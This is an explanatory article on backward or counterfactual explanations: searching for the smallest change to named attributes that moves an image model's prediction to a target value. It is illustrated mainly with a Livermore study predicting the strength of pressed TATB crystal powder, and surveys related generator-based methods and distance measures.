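# Backward explanation: finding the smallest attribute change that moves a model's prediction to a chosen value

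## The question a backward explanation answers

A backward explanation starts from a prediction that someone wants a trained machine-learning model to give, and states the smallest change to the input, in terms a person can name, that would produce it. The name comes from *Explainable Deep Learning for Uncovering Actionable Scientific Insights* (Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020), a study of crystal images at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a US government research laboratory.

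The crystals are TATB (triaminotrinitrobenzene), an explosive that, according to LLNL, can withstand extreme conditions without detonating. Chemists make it as a powder, which engineers press into solid parts. A part's strength depends a good deal on the size, size variation and porosity of the crystals in the powder. To measure strength, the laboratory pressed samples from each batch, or lot, into cylinders half an inch across and an inch tall, squeezed them slowly and recorded the peak stress, the highest load per unit of area that the cylinder bore.

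All this is slow and must be repeated for every new recipe. *Predicting Compressive Strength of Consolidated Molecular Solids* (2019) therefore proposed predicting the peak stress from electron microscope images of the loose powder. LLNL's *Machine learning accelerates high-performance materials development* reports that this method's error was 24% lower than that of the leading alternative, which relied on expert assessment and instrument data. Liu and colleagues trained their own network on 59,690 small image tiles from 30 lots, each labelled with the peak stress of its lot. Its predictions were off by about 3% on average. The training data included tiles from all 30 lots, so that figure doesn't show how accurate the network would be on powder from a new lot.

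A scientist with such a network can photograph a powder and get a prediction of its strength. This helps with screening, but a scientist who wants a stronger powder also asks how these crystals would have to differ for the prediction to be higher.

The usual tool for explaining an image network is a heatmap, which colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the prediction. This often works on a photograph of a cat, where the colour falls on a part the viewer can name, such as the head. On a crystal image, the colour falls on some crystals and not others, and the viewer has no distinct part to name. Brian Gallagher, a group leader at the laboratory, said of such images that "there aren't subparts to decompose into". A bright patch might mean that the crystal under it is large, pitted or sharp-edged.

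Palmer, Mundhenk and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining neural network predictions of material strength*, ran into this problem with the same powder and tried to make the heatmap more informative. They matched the network's internal responses at the most important places in each image to 5,640 photographs of textures with everyday names. Responses resembling "dotted" and "grid" textures went with strong lots, and those resembling "braided" and "stratified" textures went with weak lots. These matches describe the important places in words, but they only show which textures accompany strength across 30 lots. A scientist with one particular powder still has to guess what to change and by how much.

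Heatmaps can be informative on micrographs. *Machine Learning-Empowered Electromagnetic Wave Absorbing Materials* describes a study of a porous composite in which a heatmap showed that deep pores contributed more to absorption than shallow ones. A heatmap can highlight a pore because it has a location, but not average crystal size, which is a property of the whole image.

### Predictor, attributes, generator, target

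The model being explained is called the predictor, written R. It is a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula that turns numbers (here, pixel brightnesses) into other numbers using many adjustable constants called weights. The predictor is a regressor if it outputs a quantity, such as a peak stress, and a classifier if it outputs a category, such as "young" or "old" for a photograph of a face.

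An attribute is a named, adjustable property of the input, given as a number. Materials scientists estimated four attributes for each lot from the TATB images: size, porosity (how many pinholes the crystals have), polydispersity (how widely their sizes vary) and facetness (whether they have flat faces or rounded edges). Each ranges from 0 to 1, and the four numbers form the list A.

The predictor accepts only images, so Liu and colleagues connected these numbers to it with a second network, an editing generator G. G takes an image I and a list of attribute values A′ and returns G(I; A′), the image altered to match those values. For example, it can return the same patch of powder with smaller crystals. G learned from real micrographs to make edited images that look real, so its output is a plausible picture of a powder that nobody has made.

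The target, p, is the prediction someone wants. A classifier with two classes has only one alternative prediction, but a regressor has infinitely many, and an explanation of why a powder falls 50 units short may differ from an explanation of why it falls 500 short. Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, therefore regard a stated reference value as crucial for tying the explanation to what the user means to ask.

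Together, the two networks map four attribute values to a predicted stress. G produces an edited image from the values, and R predicts the stress from that image.

### Loss, gradient and back-propagation

Finding the right attribute values is a matter of many small corrections. It borrows its method from the training of neural networks.

Take an invented tile with invented numbers. Its size attribute is 0.6, the predictor gives 1,600 psi (pounds per square inch), and the target is 1,800. A loss is a number that measures how wrong the current result is. The squared gap will do, which makes the loss 200² = 40,000. Suppose further that the prediction falls by 10 psi for every 0.01 added to size, a slope of −1,000 per unit. The gradient is the slope of the loss, the rate at which it rises or falls as the attribute changes:

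gradient = −2 × (target − prediction) × (slope of the prediction) = −2 × 200 × (−1,000) = +400,000

The plus sign means that a larger size would make the loss worse, so size should come down. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the current value, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. With a multiple of one ten-millionth, the first step takes size from 0.6 to 0.56 and the prediction to 1,640 psi. The second takes size to 0.528 and the prediction to 1,672 psi. The steps shrink as the prediction approaches the target, and after twenty steps it is within 3 psi, with size a little above 0.4. With four attributes, the gradient is a list of four slopes, and each attribute changes according to its own slope.

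The example assumed a slope of −1,000. In practice the slope isn't known beforehand and has to be computed through both networks, because the attribute alters the pixels and the pixels alter the prediction. For each of the 65,536 pixels in a 256 by 256 tile, we multiply how strongly the prediction responds to the pixel by how strongly the pixel responds to the attribute. The slope is the sum of these products, which back-propagation computes efficiently. The computer first runs both networks from attributes to prediction (the forward pass). It then works back from the loss, layer by layer, through R to the edited image and through G to the attributes. One backward pass yields all four slopes.

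Carrying the gradient through the generator G restricts the search to changes in named attributes. The computation could instead stop at the edited image and adjust its pixels directly, without G. But as Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) point out in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, gradient methods of this kind are prone to produce adversarial examples, which are images with changes too faint to see that still swing the prediction. A scientist can learn nothing about crystals from such images.

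Both networks have to be differentiable for this to work. Roughly, a tiny change in the input must produce a proportionately tiny change in the output, which gives the search a slope to follow. A predictor made of rules such as "if size is below 0.5, predict 1,800" has an output that is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the thresholds. At size 0.6 the slope is zero, so it doesn't show which way to change the size. A generator that fetched the best-matching photograph from an archive would also fail, even if the photographs were good. Neural networks generally meet the condition, because people also train them by gradient descent.

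In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) compare the search with training, which changes the model's weights while the data stay fixed. The search instead changes the input and leaves the weights fixed. They found that any optimiser capable of training the model seemed to work equally well for the search.

A backward explanation starts from a wanted prediction and looks for the attributes that would produce it. Many heatmap methods run a backward pass, which *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) describes as the opposite of computing an output from an input. These methods send a signal from the output back to the image and colour the pixels accordingly, but they don't give backward explanations, because they don't look for attributes that would produce a wanted prediction. Someone who searched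 for such attributes by trying values at random would be looking for a backward explanation, even without computing a gradient.

### Forward and backward

Liu and colleagues also use the reverse approach, which they call forward explanation, where they vary an attribute and observe how the prediction changes. For one tile, they generated 11 images with size ranging from 0.0 to 1.0 and the other three attributes fixed, then plotted the predicted stress for each. This is ordinary sensitivity analysis, which takes little computation and produces a curve that is easy to read.

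*Actionable Attribution Maps for Scientific Machine Learning* (Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020), the workshop version of the study, gives two reasons for wanting more. One is that an analyst can meaningfully vary only one or two attributes at a time, because the combinations multiply. Eleven settings for each of four attributes make 14,641 edited images for a single tile, and a lot has about 2,000 tiles. Making that many images for one tile is tedious but feasible, so the difficulty with four attributes is partly that nobody can take in a four-dimensional table. With the 12 attributes that the same group varied in an earlier study of faces, the count passes three trillion. Varying one attribute at a time keeps the count small but misses the combined effects.

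The other reason is that forward analysis doesn't start from the desired output. A curve of stress against size shows the predicted stress at size 0.4. A scientist who wants 1,800 psi must find that stress on the curve and read off the size. If the curve peaks at 1,750, it doesn't show which other attribute could raise the prediction to 1,800.

These two limits are the same difficulty. With a complete grid of combinations, the scientist could find a backward explanation by brute force, marking every cell that comes close to 1,800 psi and choosing the one nearest to the present powder. Gradient descent can search for that cell without filling in the grid, but it may not find the nearest one.

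In words, then, the problem is this. Among all attribute values for which the predictor, given the edited image, returns the target, find the values closest to those the powder has now. As a formula:

minimise ‖A − A′‖ over A′

subject to R(G(I; A′)) = p

The double bars stand for a distance between two lists of numbers, which can be measured in more than one way. Only A′ changes, while the image I, its attributes A, the target p and both networks stay fixed. For a classifier, the desired class replaces p.

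Both lines are necessary. Without the condition, the best answer would be to change nothing, and without the distance there would usually be far too many answers, since one equation cannot determine four numbers. Suppose facetness also matters in the invented tile, adding 5 psi for every 0.01. The prediction then reaches 1,800 psi if size falls by 0.2, if facetness rises by 0.4, or if size falls by 0.1 and facetness rises by 0.2. If the distance is the plain sum of the changes, the three distances are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, so the backward explanation is to make the crystals smaller by 0.2 and change nothing else.

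The formula contains only R's prediction, not the actual powder's strength, so the answer is a guide to the powder only to the extent that R and G are.

### Where the idea comes from

Wachter and colleagues wrote about people subject to automated decisions, and about what European data protection law does and doesn't entitle them to know. Their standard example is an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement of the values an input had, the values it would have needed, and the score the model would then have returned, ideally with as little changed as possible. They took the idea of a "closest possible world" from philosophy and turned it into a quantity a computer can minimise. Their worked examples include a table with three columns, used to predict law students' grades. They thought the method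 needed more research for images, because a search over pixels tends to end slightly outside the space of real images. Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning*, addressed this problem by putting a generator between the search and a classifier, for handwritten digits and celebrity faces. Their search changed either named attributes or the generator's latent code, the list of mostly unnamed numbers from which it builds an image. In 2020 the group turned to a regressor and to TATB, and the July version of that work measured distance between attributes, whereas the earlier ones had measured it between images. Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022) is the journal version, titled *Attribution-Driven Explanation of the Deep Neural Network Model*.

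"Backward explanation" is this group's own name. Most of the literature uses the term "counterfactual explanation" and defines it much as Wachter and colleagues did. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) looks for the minimal change to an input that would alter the prediction, and *CAR-MIL* (2026) still builds on the 2017 cost function. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) presents the search as minimising the sum of a distance loss and a prediction loss. Optimisation researchers may call the problem inverse classification. *Inverse classification with logistic and softmax classifiers* (2023) defines this as finding an input that the model will classify as desired, whereas training infers the model and prediction infers the output. Inverse classification belongs to the large class of inverse problems, which *xInv* (Memery, Denamganai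 and colleagues, 2025) describes as estimating the inputs to a known forward model so that it produces a desired outcome.

Most of these definitions cover changes to any kind of input. The Livermore version is narrower because it only allows changes to attributes that scientists already have words for. It also addresses regressors, which is less common. Ha and Bender, who use diffusion models (a newer kind of image generator) to generate counterfactual images for regressors, mention an earlier method for crowd images that could only maximize or minimize the predicted number of pedestrians.

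## Attributes and the generator that edits them

In a backward explanation, the editing generator G supplies the named attributes that the search adjusts. It also restricts the search to inputs that could exist.

A tool can do one of these jobs without the other. A short program that enlarged every bright blob in a micrograph would provide an adjustable attribute called "size", but its output would soon stop looking like a real micrograph. Many image generators, by contrast, draw convincing pictures from a list of numbers that have no names.

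### How a generator learns to edit

For their 2019 study of celebrity faces, Liu and colleagues used AttGAN, a face-editing network that Zhenliang He and colleagues published the same year. It trains on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each, such as "Eyeglasses", "Young" and "Bald". CelebA doesn't contain the same photograph with and without glasses, so the training can't compare an edited face with a correct version and relies on indirect checks instead.

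An encoder first compresses the photograph I into a latent code z, which is meant to hold everything about the face that the decoder will need. A decoder then builds an image from z and a list of attribute values. The generator is the two in sequence:

G(I; A′) = Dec(Enc(I), A′)

During training, the decoder processes each code twice. In one pass it receives the photograph's own attributes, A, and should reproduce the photograph. The reconstruction loss measures how far the output pixels are from the originals. Minimizing this loss pushes the code to keep whatever the attributes leave out, such as the shape of the jaw or the wall behind the person.

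In the other pass, the decoder receives changed attributes, for instance with "Eyeglasses" switched from 0 to 1. There is no correct image to compare the result with, so the loss is computed using an attribute classifier, a network that predicts attribute labels from photographs. If the classifier gives a probability q that the face wears glasses, the loss is −log q when the requested value is 1 and −log(1 − q) when it is 0. For a requested value of 1, the loss is 0.11 when q is 0.9 and 1.61 when q is 0.2.

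Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Counterfactuals for Neural Networks via Attribute-Informed Perturbation*, write the general recipe as one sum, averaged over the training photographs:

training loss = Σᵢ [−aᵢ log Cᵢ(Î) − (1 − aᵢ) log(1 − Cᵢ(Î))] + ‖I − Î‖

Here Î is the decoded image, aᵢ is the requested value of attribute i, and Cᵢ is the attribute classifier's probability for that attribute. AttGAN also trains a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish real photographs from edited ones, while the generator learns to produce edits that the discriminator classifies as real. This adversarial training makes AttGAN a generative adversarial network (GAN).

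Each check prevents a failure that the others allow. With only the reconstruction loss, the decoder could ignore the attribute list, because the code can already contain the information about the glasses. With only the attribute classifier, the decoder could produce a smudge that the classifier labels as glasses but a person would not. With only the discriminator, the decoder could produce a convincing photograph of someone else.

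AttGAN is trained without the predictor R, so its edits can reveal something about R only through the search, which runs after training. The attribute labels are all 0 or 1, but the search uses gradient descent, which moves in small steps, so it also passes through values such as 0.3, for which no labelled photograph exists.

### Codes without names

Many image collections have no attribute labels. For these, Liu and colleagues ran the same search on the latent code. In their example, a GAN turned ten unnamed numbers into a handwritten digit, and gradient descent adjusted those numbers until a digit classifier changed its prediction. On the way from a 9 to a 6, the image first turned into a 0.

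Such a search produces a pair of pictures, before and after, and a person has to put the difference into words. This is easy when a 9 has become a 6, but a person comparing two patches of powder has much of the same difficulty that scientists had with heatmaps.

Goldwasser and Hooker put names to the change after the search has finished. Their search uses no distance penalty. It starts from the photograph's code and repeats one step until the prediction reaches the target:

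z ← z + η × (gradient of R(G(z)) with respect to z)

The step size is η, and the sign flips when the prediction has to fall. The paper compares this to an adversarial attack on the code. Its face experiments used StyleGAN3, a GAN with unnamed codes. For each CelebA label, a small statistical model was fitted to estimate the attribute from the code. An attribute's score is the change in its estimate, divided by the attribute's range. If the estimated probability of lipstick drops from 0.9 to 0.2, lipstick scores −0.7.

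The scores, averaged over 100 searches for each predictor, linked youth with makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows. However, they can only measure labelled attributes. In one search on a gender predictor, the hair became much shorter, but no score showed it because CelebA has no label for hair length. The nearest label, wavy hair, appeared in the averages instead.

When the attributes are named and the code is fixed, the list A′ includes every setting that the search changed. Scores added afterwards only describe the change and may miss part of it. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest closing this gap by restricting each gradient step to directions that correspond to labelled attributes, which would let their search edit those attributes directly.

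### Moving attributes and code together

Yang and colleagues' method, Attribute-Informed Perturbation (AIP), adjusts the named attributes and the unnamed code at the same time. It starts from the encoder's values for the input, z₀ and A, and lowers this loss:

loss = prediction loss(R(Dec(z, A′)), target) + α × (‖z − z₀‖ + ‖A′ − A‖)

The weight α sits on the distance penalty, so a larger α keeps the edit closer to the original and lets fewer searches succeed. Each round computes the gradient by back-propagation and updates both lists:

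z ← z − μ × (gradient with respect to z)

A′ ← A′ − γ × (gradient with respect to A′)

It then multiplies the step sizes μ and γ by a factor β below 1 and checks the prediction. The loop ends when the predictor outputs the target class or after the maximum number of rounds.

For faces, Yang and colleagues set α to 1.5, μ to 2, γ to 3 and β to 0.9, with a limit of 500 rounds. With β at 0.9, the steps fall below 1% of their initial size after 44 rounds, so most of the 500 rounds change very little. When the loop fails, the published procedure reports that no valid counterfactual exists, but the failure shows only that this search path, with these step sizes, didn't reach one.

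The test used 500 celebrity faces and a predictor that told men from women with 95.67% accuracy. AIP changed the predicted class more often than the other counterfactual methods, and a version that updated the latent code at random did poorly. AIP also altered the smallest share of the code's 1,024 numbers, but that comparison favours AIP because the test measured every method's images with AIP's own encoder. AIP also works on text. Given a complaint about "the worst walmart neighborhood market", it produced a sentence about the best one.

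Letting the search change the code as well as the attributes gives it more ways to reach the chosen prediction, but the list of attribute changes then leaves out part of the edit, because the code's unnamed numbers have changed too. A scientist who wants the list to specify the whole edit has reason to keep the code fixed, even if some searches then fail.

### The same search on raw pixels

An adversarial example can also contain visible changes, as long as people find them meaningless. As an optimisation problem it is very close to a counterfactual. Yang and colleagues set the two side by side, roughly as follows:

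adversarial example: the smallest δ for which R(I + δ) ≠ R(I)

counterfactual: the I′ closest to I for which R(I′) = target and P(I′) > η

P(I′) is the probability of finding such an input in real data, and η is a threshold (unrelated to the step size above). Apart from the chosen target, the condition on P is the only formal difference. Nobody can write down P for photographs or micrographs, so the generator has to be used in place of P.

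The invented tile from the previous section, whose prediction must rise by another 200 psi, shows what goes wrong without that condition. Suppose that taking any single pixel from black to white, a range of 255 brightness steps, moves the prediction by 1 psi, up for some pixels and down for others. Changing all 65,536 pixels by one step each, in whichever direction raises the prediction, then adds 65,536 ÷ 255, or about 257 psi, and no viewer could see the difference.

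A real change in crystal size alters the pixels in a fixed pattern, so many of the pixels' small effects on the prediction cancel out. A search over pixels can choose each pixel's change so that all these effects move the prediction in the same direction. The gradient lists how much the prediction changes with each pixel, so gradient descent starts making such changes almost at once.

*Latent-CF* (Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues, 2020) ran both searches on a classifier that tells handwritten 4s from 9s. Descent on the pixels changed 96.9% of them. Descent on the latent code of an autoencoder, an encoder and decoder trained only to reproduce their input, changed 29.7% of the pixels, mostly around the digit. On loan records with only six entries, the two searches changed the same share of entries, and the paper remarks that such a classifier is harder to game. The problem grows with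 the number of inputs, so it is worse for images.

In the face test by Yang and colleagues, one method, a standard pixel attack called the fast gradient sign method, beat AIP at changing the predicted class and succeeded on nearly every face. But the altered photographs looked the same as the originals, so a viewer had nothing to reason about. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence of a good explanation.

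### Does a realistic image make a meaningful change?

The usual argument for a generator is that it only draws realistic inputs, so any change found through it is meaningful. Liu and colleagues wrote that a GAN "guarantees" a search among meaningful images. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Every image the generator draws, at any setting, could occur.
2. With its settings unchanged, the generator returns the original input, or something the predictor scores the same.
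3. Moving a handle changes the property it names and nothing else.
4. The parts of the image that change are the parts the predictor responds to.

A decoder returns an image for any attribute values, including combinations that may not occur in real images, such as a face with both "Bald" and "Bangs" set to 1. The discriminator only checked settings that came up in training. The search moves toward the settings that change the prediction fastest instead of sampling at random, and the generator may produce poor images at those settings.

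Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, estimate how often this happens with a predictor that recognises blond hair. They searched the latent space of Stable Diffusion 3, a large ready-made image generator related to the diffusion models that Ha and Bender used on age regressors. They counted a successful edit as non-adversarial if it also changed the answer of a second classifier, trained to imitate the predictor but respond more smoothly. When the search used the predictor's own gradient, only 44.4% of the successful edits passed this test, even though a strong generator produced all of them.

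Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image raised the share to 80.0%. Taking the gradient from a smoothed imitation of the predictor raised it to 86.7%. The 86.7% is somewhat inflated because the judging classifier had the same kind of training as the imitation, but the 80.0% doesn't have that advantage. SCE, a related method with a generator trained for the task, reached 100%. Gradient quality seems to matter as much as generator quality.

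A generator can also produce adversarial examples. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to draw images that the predictor would put in a chosen class. When they also rewarded the decoder for staying close to the original pixels, it returned near-copies with faint noise that changed the prediction.

They then tested several methods by blurring the edited images, which removes faint noise, and checking whether the model still predicted the new class. On handwritten digits, four of the methods had reached the target class every time before blurring. After blurring, a direct pixel attack kept 74% of its successes, the GAN-based C3LT kept 79%, and their own method kept 99%. ExpGAN, which is also GAN-based, kept 61%, less than the attack it was supposed to improve on. The test is rough, because blurring can also erase thin strokes that belong to a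 genuine edit and doesn't remove all noise. On images of blood cells, their smallest edits looked adversarial to them but still passed 99% of the time.

**The generator has to reproduce the original input before the search starts.** The copy is never perfect. Suppose the predictor gives 1,600 psi for the invented tile and 1,650 psi for the generator's unedited copy. If the search ends at 1,800 psi, a quarter of the gain comes from the copying. Goldwasser and Hooker show three faces whose copies had a different profile, different eyes or different hair before any edit.

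In the AIP loop, this error could produce an explanation in which no attribute has changed. The loop tests the decoded image, so it stops before making any edit if the copy already falls in the target class. To guard against this, one can run the predictor on the unedited copy, G(I; A), report the result, and measure the change from there.

**A handle should change only the attribute it names.** Attributes that occur together in the training photographs tend to change together in the generator, which researchers call entanglement. If most bald men in the photographs are also old, raising "Bald" may deepen the wrinkles too. The attribute classifier won't detect this because it only checks whether the man is bald. Facetness in the TATB generator has a problem of this kind, discussed with the crystal results.

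Editing is harder with unnamed codes than with named attributes. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent code as a mixture of class content (which digit it is) and everything else (the handwriting). A generator trained without labels spreads both over all the numbers in the code, which the paper calls a flattened code. A step that changes the digit will then usually change the handwriting too. The search may also pass through other classes before it reaches the target, as when Liu and colleagues' 9 became a 0 on its way to a 6. Where the predictor is very confident, its output hardly changes, so the gradient is close to zero and the search stalls.

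LeapFactual replaces the gradient search with flow matching, in which a network learns a direction of travel for every point in the latent space. The method follows these directions backwards under the current class label to remove class information from the code, then forwards under the target label to add the new class. It repeats this in small leaps until the predictor gives the target class. On handwritten digits, with the same autoencoder for both methods, a gradient search over the flattened code reached the target class 82.8% of the time, with an average error in stroke thickness of 17%. LeapFactual reached it 98.7% of the time, with an average error of 8%. Cao and colleagues measured the thickness error against the autoencoder's copy of each digit, so it excludes errors introduced by the copying.

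They also tested whether the edited images were good examples of their new class. They trained a weak classifier of galaxy shapes on a fifth of the available images, edited each of those images into every other class, and added the results to the training data under the new labels. Accuracy fell from 81.1% to 79.7%. The edited images had crossed the classifier's boundary but were not convincing examples of the new class. A second version of the method continues past the boundary and adds more of the target class, and with its images accuracy rose to 82.4%.

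Which version explains the classifier better depends on the question. The edit that stops at the boundary shows what the classifier accepts, including its mistakes, while the edit that goes further is more informative about galaxies and less informative about the classifier.

**The predictor responds to what changed.** A realistic, clean edit can still be uninformative if it shows what the generator has learned about the world but little about the predictor. LeapFactual risks this because the flow sets the direction of every change, while the predictor labels the training images and determines when editing stops.

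*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to gauge the problem. It also uses a flow, but one that works directly on pixels, so no autoencoder can distort the input when the method runs. During training, it pairs each image with a similar one from the target class and learns to turn the first into the second. An extra term, with weight λ, rewards changes that make the predictor give the target class. Producing an edit then takes a single pass of 40 steps, with no search. The edits reached the target class for 99.6% of handwritten digits and 100% of the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10.

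The authors then retrained the flow on CIFAR-10 with λ set to zero. The predictor still sorted the training images into classes but no longer guided the edits. Even so, 68.9% of the edits changed its prediction. A flow that has learned what ships look like can turn a frog into a ship, and almost any competent classifier will classify the result as a ship, so such an edit can't show what is peculiar to one predictor.

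The opposite experiment kept only the predictor's term. The edits succeeded 48.9% of the time, and their distance from real images, on a standard statistical measure, rose from 63 to 445. Such a method needs both terms, so its edits reflect both the predictor and the flow. In most of the examples that Sevellec and colleagues plotted, the prediction changed early and the rest of the path served to make the image convincing, so much of the edit is unnecessary for someone who wants the smallest change.

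High-resolution faces from SCE-LITE-HQ show how hard it is to separate the classifier's influence on an edit from the generator's. When the search changed the prediction of a blond-hair classifier, the eyes changed colour as well. Zeid and Bender interpret this as evidence that the classifier had learned the link between blue eyes and blond hair. But a generator trained on a huge collection of photographs could have learned the same link, and changed the eyes even if their colour had no effect on the classifier's prediction. A forward explanation, which would edit only the eyes and check whether the prediction moves, would help to settle the question.

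### A handle for the answer itself

Sometimes one of the generator's editable attributes is the property that the predictor estimates. Liu and colleagues wanted to explain a classifier that sorts faces into young and old, and AttGAN has a "Young" attribute. A search over all the attributes would probably have changed only that one, giving the circular explanation that the classifier would label the face old if it looked older.

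To avoid changing age itself, the search keeps "Young" at its original value and adjusts only the 12 other attributes. It does this by ignoring the gradient's entry for "Young". The search then looks for other changes that would make the classifier call this face old.

Yang and colleagues mention no such step. To explain a male-or-female predictor, they used a generator that had a "Male" attribute. In a separate example, they applied AIP to one face that an age classifier had labeled old. Besides the age attribute, the largest changes were in "Male", bushy eyebrows, black hair and bangs. They concluded that the classifier may have a gender bias, but one face is weak evidence for this. The search also changed the age attribute, so the result doesn't show how much "Male" contributed. Changing "Male" alone would test this directly, as long as the generator doesn't also change how old the face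 looks.

Freezing an attribute stops the search from editing it directly, but the property it names can still change in the image. In AIP, the search can also change the unnamed code, which can make a face look older without changing "Young". Even if the code is fixed, entangled attributes can have the same effect. If raising "Bald" also deepens the wrinkles, the search can age the face by raising "Bald", and the explanation will wrongly name hair as the cause.

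The crystal study avoids the obvious form of the problem because none of its four attributes measures strength. If someone added an expert's strength grade to the list, the search could simply raise the grade.

### Doing without a separate generator

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that a generator is the wrong tool for examining a predictor because it explains one black box with another. When an edited scan changes the diagnosis, an auditor can't easily tell whether the edit reflects the predictor, what the generator has learned about scans, or an artifact of the search.

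The paper's own method uses no training or gradients. For a scan that the predictor classifies as healthy, it finds the most similar scan classified as diseased. An existing tool, ReX, has already found a minimal set of pixels in that second scan that is enough for the "diseased" classification when everything else is masked. The method marks out a small rectangle at the corresponding place in the healthy scan, shifts the pixels inside it step by step towards the brightness values of the ReX pixels, and queries the predictor after each step. If the classification doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle.

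Kelly and colleagues tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions. It succeeded on 85% of the brain scans within a tight limit on visible change, and on 67% of the skin images within a looser limit. At small distances it did better on both than a GAN and a diffusion model, but those two generators succeeded more often on the skin images when larger changes were allowed.

The GAN also turned different scans into nearly the same image. Measured pixel by pixel, each edited brain scan differed from its original at least as much as 99% of pairs of different scans differ from each other. Such an edit explains nothing about the particular patient. Both generators were trained with the default settings of their published code, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

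This method deliberately drops the condition on P because it aims to expose the predictor's errors. A brightened patch that no tumour would produce therefore counts as a success if the predictor classifies it as diseased. By the definition above, some of these results may be adversarial examples. Those can be what an auditor is looking for, but a chemist who wants to make a different powder can't use them.

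Chowdhury and colleagues take a middle course. They let the predictor itself decide where the edited input should lie. The last stage of many image classifiers turns the image into a list of features and separates each pair of classes with a flat boundary in the space of those features. The nearest point on the other side then needs no search. If d is the signed distance from the input's features z to the boundary, and n is the unit direction at right angles to it, the path is

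z_k = z − 2k·d·n

with k running from 0 to 1. At k = 0.5 the point lies on the boundary. At k = 1 it is the mirror image of the start, with the probabilities of the two classes swapped.

The method chooses how to change the features without using a generator, but it still needs one to show the result, a decoder trained to turn the features into a picture. Because the predictor's features had discarded fine detail, the decoder's output on larger images was blurred or artificial until it could also draw on earlier layers of the predictor. The method also doesn't supply named attributes, so someone has to compare the two pictures and say what changed.

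## What counts as the smallest change

Crystal size and porosity are different quantities, so finding the smallest change requires first deciding how large a change in one counts the same as a given change in the other. The distance ‖A − A′‖ determines this, and two reasonable distances can lead to different attributes for the same input and predictor.

### Counting, adding and squaring

Most methods use one of three distances, or a mixture. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the changes in the attributes, then

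L0 = the number of changes that are not zero

L1 = |d₁| + |d₂| + …

L2 = √(d₁² + d₂² + …)

L0 doesn't measure how far an attribute moves. L1 is the plain sum from the invented tile example in the first section, and L2 is straight-line distance.

Suppose a predictor depends on two attributes. One unit of the first raises the prediction by 4, one unit of the second raises it by 3, and the user wants a rise of 2. Any pair of changes (a, b) with 4a + 3b = 2 reaches the target. Here are three of them:

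| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0.667) | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| (0.32, 0.24) | 2 | 0.56 | 0.4 |

The smallest change under L1 is (0.5, 0), which affects only the first attribute. Under L2 it is (0.32, 0.24), which affects both. The first two rows are tied under L0.

Under L1, every unit of change counts the same, so the smallest change alters only the attribute with the most effect per unit. L2 squares each change, so a small change adds little to the total and a large one adds a lot. The smallest L2 change therefore alters both attributes in proportion to their slopes, 4 to 3.

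On a plot with the change a on one axis and the change b on the other, the pairs that reach the target form a straight line. All pairs within a given L1 distance of zero form a diamond with its corners on the axes, and all pairs within a given L2 distance form a disc. As the diamond grows, it first touches the line at a corner, where one of the two changes is exactly zero. If the two slopes are equal, a whole side touches at once and L1 has no single answer. A growing disc first touches the line where its edge runs parallel to it, and that point lies on an axis only if one attribute has no effect. With four attributes, the diamond has eight corners, and three of the four changes are zero at each. This is why L1 tends to give sparse answers, which change few attributes.

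Minimizing the L1 size only tends to put the whole change in one attribute, because real predictors are nonlinear. Suppose the first attribute has diminishing returns, so that changing it by a raises the prediction by 4a − 4a². This is at most 1, so the first attribute can't supply the whole rise of 2. The best L1 change is (0.125, 0.521), which uses the first attribute until its effect per unit drops to 3, the same as the second attribute's, and then uses the second for the rest.

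Limits on the attributes have a similar effect. If the first attribute can't rise by more than 0.3, the L1 answer to the original problem becomes (0.3, 0.267), a total change of 0.567. Moving only the second attribute would take a change of 0.667. The L0 answer would still be (0, 0.667), since that changes only one attribute.

Someone who wants few changes might therefore prefer to count them directly. But the count jumps when an attribute leaves its starting value and is flat everywhere else, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. *GeCo* (Schleich, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a system for explaining decisions about records such as loan applications, does not use gradients. It starts from the applicant's record, alters and recombines entries, and keeps the best candidates, trying those with few changes first. Its distance is a weighted mix of the number of changes (L0), their total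 size (L1) and the largest single change. The drawback is that it has to run the model on thousands of candidates.

*S-CFE* (Sadiku, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) also allows a compromise between L0 and L1, which raises the size of each change, |d|, to a power p below 1 and adds the results. With p = ½, the capped answer (0.3, 0.267) has a total of √0.3 + √0.267 = 1.06, and (0, 0.667) has a total of √0.667 = 0.82. The single change is again smaller, as it is under L0.

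### The units decide

In the problem without the cap, if the second attribute is measured in units twice as large, one unit raises the prediction by 6. The L1 answer then switches from raising the first attribute to raising the second, (0, 0.333), although neither the predictor nor the input has changed.

The L2 answer also depends on the units, though it changes gradually as they change. Here it becomes (0.154, 0.231), or (0.154, 0.462) in the old units. So "smallest" is undefined until someone fixes the attributes' scales.

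The four TATB attributes all run from 0 to 1, and Schleich and colleagues similarly divide each numerical change by the attribute's range. Scaling by range can mislead, though, because the range depends only on the attribute's lowest and highest values. A single extreme batch of powder can therefore make every ordinary change look small.

Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing by the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much an attribute typically varies in the data. To compute it, find the attribute's median, list how far each example lies from that median, and take the median of the list:

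MADₖ = median of |Xₖ − median(Xₖ)|

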